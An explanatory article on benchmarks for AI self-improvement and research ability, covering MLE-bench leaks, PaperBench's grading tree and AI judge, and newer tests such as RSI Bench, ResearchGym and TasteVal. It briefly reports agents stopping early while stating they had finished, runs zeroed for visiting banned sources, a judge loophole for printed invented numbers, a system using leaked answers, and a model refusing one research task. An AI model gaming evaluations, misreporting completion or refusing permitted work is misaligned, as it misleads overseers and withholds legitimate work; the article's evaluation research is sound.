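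The highest score that month was 77.8%, from a system called Disarray that combined four models. Its developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers. At least four of the competitions have such leaks. In one, agents predict which people requesting a free pizza online would get one, and the data include a field with the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. An agent can benefit from this without trying to cheat, because an ordinary model trained on all the fields will learn to rely on that one. Systems whose developers reported no leaks may therefore have gained a little from them too. The benchmark's maintainers put off fixing the leaks to avoid invalidating scores already on the leaderboard.

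Another three competitions have the opposite problem. The best human score is almost the same as the median, so whether an agent wins a medal depends on differences in accuracy too small to matter much in practice.

### How OpenAI tests for self-improvement now

OpenAI still uses MLE-bench, but in a version that differs in most respects from the one Aung helped build. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original competitions and replaced others with problems from 2025 and 2026, including an Arc Institute challenge about simulating cells. The newer problems reduce the risk of contamination.

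An agent can now submit up to three times and see its score on the test set each time. This partly solves the problem of choosing its best solution, but someone working on a new problem couldn't check their solutions this way.

OpenAI no longer scores agents by medals. It first generates a set of strong solutions by giving an AI system extra compute, then scores an agent by where its solution would rank among them. This keeps the test useful once agents outperform most people, but it gives up the comparison with human competitors, which was one of the two main aims of the original design. A percentile among AI solutions also can't be compared directly with the 16.9% from 2024.

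MLE-Bench Revised is one of five tests that OpenAI used to judge whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The other four are closer to the daily work of an AI company:

- Debugging: the agent looks for the causes of 41 real problems from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
- Kernels: the agent writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
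- NanoGPT: the agent tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of the original time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
- PostTrainBench Lite: the agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a language model that has had only its basic training. It gets full marks for matching a version that has already been trained to follow instructions.

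Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78.05%). It did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the High threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), neither had any of the three models it covered, which were released that July.

That changed within months, when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, the first of its publicly released models to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards closely, praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra meets the threshold, but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates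 the evaluations OpenAI used to assess the High threshold from those it ran for information.

Outsiders have few ways to check such a decision. Anyone with enough computing power can run the original MLE-bench, although attempting every competition once takes 1,800 GPU hours. But the debugging problems come from OpenAI's private research, and the kernel test needs the company's own hardware.

### From Kaggle to open-ended research

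Chan and colleagues believed that a model that solves a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now win medals in most of the competitions, so researchers can check this belief against other evidence.

The MLE-bench paper gives the main reason to doubt that gains on the benchmark carry over to real AI research. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean and well-documented data, and a metric to improve. In real research the problem may be vague, and finding the right data and metric is part of the work. The way agents improved at MLE-bench strengthens the doubt. AIDE writes many programs and pursues the ones that do best, which works well only when there is a metric to rank them. Gains from searching harder for a high score may not carry over to work that has no score.

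OpenAI's debugging test is some evidence for the claim. A researcher with a failed experiment has to work out what went wrong from a large amount of code and results, with no metric that rises as they get closer. Astra's score of 32 out of 41 suggests that recent models can do a good deal of this work. That score doesn't show that MLE-bench results would have predicted this ability, since newer models have improved at almost everything at once.

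Yi and Gosai (2026) reported less encouraging results in December in *Introducing RSI Bench*. About 60 researchers wrote 45 tasks for the benchmark, covering ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to designing new model architectures. The agent starts with a working solution, and its score is the share of the gap between that solution and a perfect result that it closes. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, the most of any of the 13 models. On tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

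Yi and Gosai concluded that AI systems cannot yet drive their own improvement. The low percentages make the systems look somewhat weaker than they are, because a perfect result may be impossible. Some tasks count zero error as perfect, and no model can predict every next word of ordinary text. A 6% improvement on a sound training method could be valuable to an AI company. Even so, a model that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement made uneven progress on these tasks, which are more orderly than much research because each comes with a working baseline and a score.

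The paper's claim is therefore reasonable for engineering work in which someone has already decided what to improve and how to measure it, which includes a lot of what AI companies do. MLE-bench offers much weaker support for extending the claim to research in which the agent must choose the question, because none of its 75 competitions requires that.

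## PaperBench: replicating published research from scratch

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an AI agent can replicate a research paper from scratch. The agent has to work out what the researchers did, write all the code, run the experiments and get the same results. Kaggle contestants, by contrast, start with clean data and a metric to improve. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) called many Kaggle competitions dated and relatively simple, and wanted tasks closer to current research. Aung was one of eight equal contributors among the thirteen authors.

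The benchmark has 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected as spotlights or for talks. One examines how a common training method makes a language model's output less toxic. The team left out papers whose experiments needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. It asked the researchers behind 42 papers for help, and those behind 20 agreed.

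The agent receives the paper and clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses and gave 10 of its 646 runs a score of zero.

The agent submits a folder of code with a script that runs everything. The graders copy the folder to a clean machine with one GPU and run the script there, so that they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into its files beforehand. They allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes, which is probably too short for much of the training in these papers.

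### The grading tree

Few agents replicate a whole paper, so the team needed a way to give partial credit. It broke each paper into a tree of requirements. The top level is the replication of the paper's main contributions, the next covers each contribution separately, and the bottom level consists of narrow requirements that someone who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these narrow requirements in total, each graded pass or fail. Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors, and the agent never sees it.

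The bottom requirements are of three types:

- Code written (3,674 requirements): the source code appears to implement some part of the paper correctly.
- Code run (4,076): that part ran successfully on the clean machine.
- Result matched (566): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Each branch has a weight for its importance, and its score is the weighted average of the branches beneath it. Suppose a tree has a code branch with a weight of 3 and a result branch with a weight of 1. An agent that meets two-thirds of the code requirements and matches no results gets

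(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 50%

although it has reproduced nothing. If the two branches had equal weight, the same work would score 33%. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that other trees for the same papers would be just as valid. A PaperBench score is therefore a measure of progress towards a replication, on a scale that depends on the team's judgement about what matters.

### The AI judge

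An expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so the team used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. It grades one requirement at a time, reading the paper and the most relevant files to check whether the submission meets it.

To test the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. It summarised the agreement with an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of truly met requirements that the judge passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

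F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 a paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830.

o3-mini was most reliable on matched results, with an F1 of 0.94, and least reliable on written code, with 0.72. This is unfortunate, because agents earn most of their points for written code. There is also a possible loophole in the grading of results. For those requirements the judge reads the output and the main script but not the rest of the source code, so it might accept invented numbers that a program printed during the clean run. This can't have mattered much in 2025, when agents matched almost no results.

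Judge errors can also distort the gaps between agents. Suppose a judge fails 25% of the requirements a submission meets and passes 5% of those it doesn't. A submission that deserves 20% would get 19% (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05), and one that deserves 60% would get 47%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, and the error is larger for the better agent. Scores from judges with different error rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

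Coarser grading led the judge to give much higher scores. It gave one submission 93% when the team had it grade the work as a whole, but 25% when it checked all 361 requirements separately.

### Scores in 2025

The team first ran six models in a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, with up to 12 hours for each paper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the rest scored below 10%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, with output stating that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve.

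A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one small step at a time. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead. Because the team changed the stopping rule and the prompts together, the experiment doesn't show which change lowered Claude's score. Starace and colleagues suspected the prompts, which seemed to suit OpenAI's models better, and thought Claude might have beaten o1 if they had barred it from stopping but left the prompts alone.

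Scores by type of requirement show how little of this was replication in the ordinary sense.

| | Code written | Code run | Result matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote a lot of plausible code but seldom got it to run as the paper required. Tripling o1's time did not improve its code score.

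Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, before grading. For researchers with less money, the team released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the written code. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 a paper. But it drops the two types of requirement that agents found hardest and keeps the one that the judge grades least accurately. o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so Code-Dev results predict less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. *DeepCode*, a 2025 paper on a system that turns research papers into code, used Code-Dev to compare the system with commercial agents and human experts. This comparison can show who writes more convincing code, but not whether the code reproduces the findings.

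### The human baseline

Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four of the papers. Each paper had three independent attempts by people who felt confident they could replicate it. They worked part-time, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. Hours when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended counted as working time.

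On the three papers where a participant reached 48 hours, the best human attempts scored 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, since their score uses the best of three attempts while o1's results over time are averages of repeated runs. The participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so 41.4% is the score of people working with the AI tools of the time. With only three papers, one unusually good or bad attempt would move the average a lot.

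The experts scored 41.4%, but even the original researchers' code wouldn't be expected to get full marks, because Starace and colleagues found that it was often incomplete or had bugs.

o1 was ahead at first. It produced a lot of code within an hour, while people were probably still reading the paper, but then its score barely moved, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. By then the easy points for written code were gone. The remaining ones required an agent to run experiments, notice what had gone wrong and decide what to fix first, and o1 was bad at this.

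In RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven open-ended research engineering tasks, agents also beat human experts under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. Most RE-Bench tasks let the agent check its score as it works, whereas PaperBench hides the grading tree. Since the same pattern appears in both benchmarks, o1 is unlikely to have stalled on PaperBench merely because it couldn't see which points it was missing.

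### Newer scores

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports the most recent results for the full benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in the company's Codex scaffold. The researchers' own system, AiScientist, scored 33.7% with the Chinese model GLM-5, which scored 22.6% in BasicAgent.

AiScientist is an attempt to fix the stalling. It divides the work among specialist agents that record their plans, experiments and failures in shared files, so later agents can continue from what earlier ones learned. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, its PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points.

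None of these systems passed the human baseline of 41.4%. On the three papers in the human comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 33.1%, and AiScientist's best average was 33.9%, with Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used a different judge and GPU and gave the agents 24 hours. Code for almost all of the papers was online before the newer models were trained, so contamination could have raised their scores above what they could achieve from a paper alone.

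GPT-5.5 is no longer close to the best model, though, and OpenAI has stopped publishing PaperBench results that would settle the question. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on ten of the papers and reported a new high among its models. It no longer included PaperBench in its tests for self-improvement when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and PaperBench wasn't one of the five tests it used for GPT-6 Astra.

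A newer benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), extends the approach beyond machine learning to key experiments from papers in 12 research areas. The agent has to work in the kind of software environment each field requires. As in PaperBench, it submits code that must run again from a clean start, and it never sees the grading rubric.

### Research without a paper to copy

An agent replicating a paper is told that the method works, which experiments to run and roughly what the results should be, all of which the original researchers had to find out.

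ResearchGym tests some of the missing work. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the older methods it was compared with and the code that measured success. The agent has to invent a method of its own and beat the older ones. The original measuring code supplies the grade, so the score doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion. (An AI system does inspect the logs for cheating.)

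An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs and finished 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It stopped improving after about nine hours. The researchers found that it was impatient, managed its time badly and was overconfident in weak ideas. Its one successful run also beat the method in the published paper, an ICML spotlight. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic.

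Five tasks are too few to give a precise success rate. The budgets were also small. One task had $10 for model fees, whereas it cost about $400 for o1 to attempt one PaperBench paper. But the successful run shows that agents with a low average can still occasionally produce a result good enough to publish.

A ResearchGym agent can fail because it has poor ideas or because it can't program them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated these two causes. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, now at P-Zero Research, are almost certainly the same people who co-wrote MLE-bench and PaperBench with Aung, since both names match and the subject is the same.

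In TasteVal, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs and runs each experiment. The researchers keep the eight tasks secret to prevent contamination. In an example task they published but didn't use, the goal is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU.

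The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. The experts used the same programming agent but could not use AI to help design experiments. They were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

The main measure is how much GPU time a model needs to match a given result. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, on seven of the eight tasks. It refused the other one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, most of which was evidently salary.

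This is a strong result, since the comparison is with the best human attempt on each task and the model's figure is an average over six. It also suggests that the stalling seen in 2025 is no longer general. In the last ten GPU hours, 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 improved on their solution, compared with only 21% of GPT-5's. However, unlike the strongest human participants, Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck.

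How far the result extends to ordinary research is less certain, because every TasteVal task has a fast and reliable score and most research doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

The researchers also had a model check 540 of the models' final solutions for new ideas, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The better ones mostly combined known techniques. But none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either, so these tasks may not require one, or 40 hours may be too short to find one.

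TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, because the researchers supply it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, describes a six-day study that comes closer to testing this. Two human teams were working on open problems for conference papers, and an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8 began from the same point as they did. It had a computing budget but no scientific help. The survey reports that the agent did substantial engineering, but neither of its two papers made real progress and experts rejected both. On TasteVal's well-defined tasks, the same model had been 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference within the margin of error.
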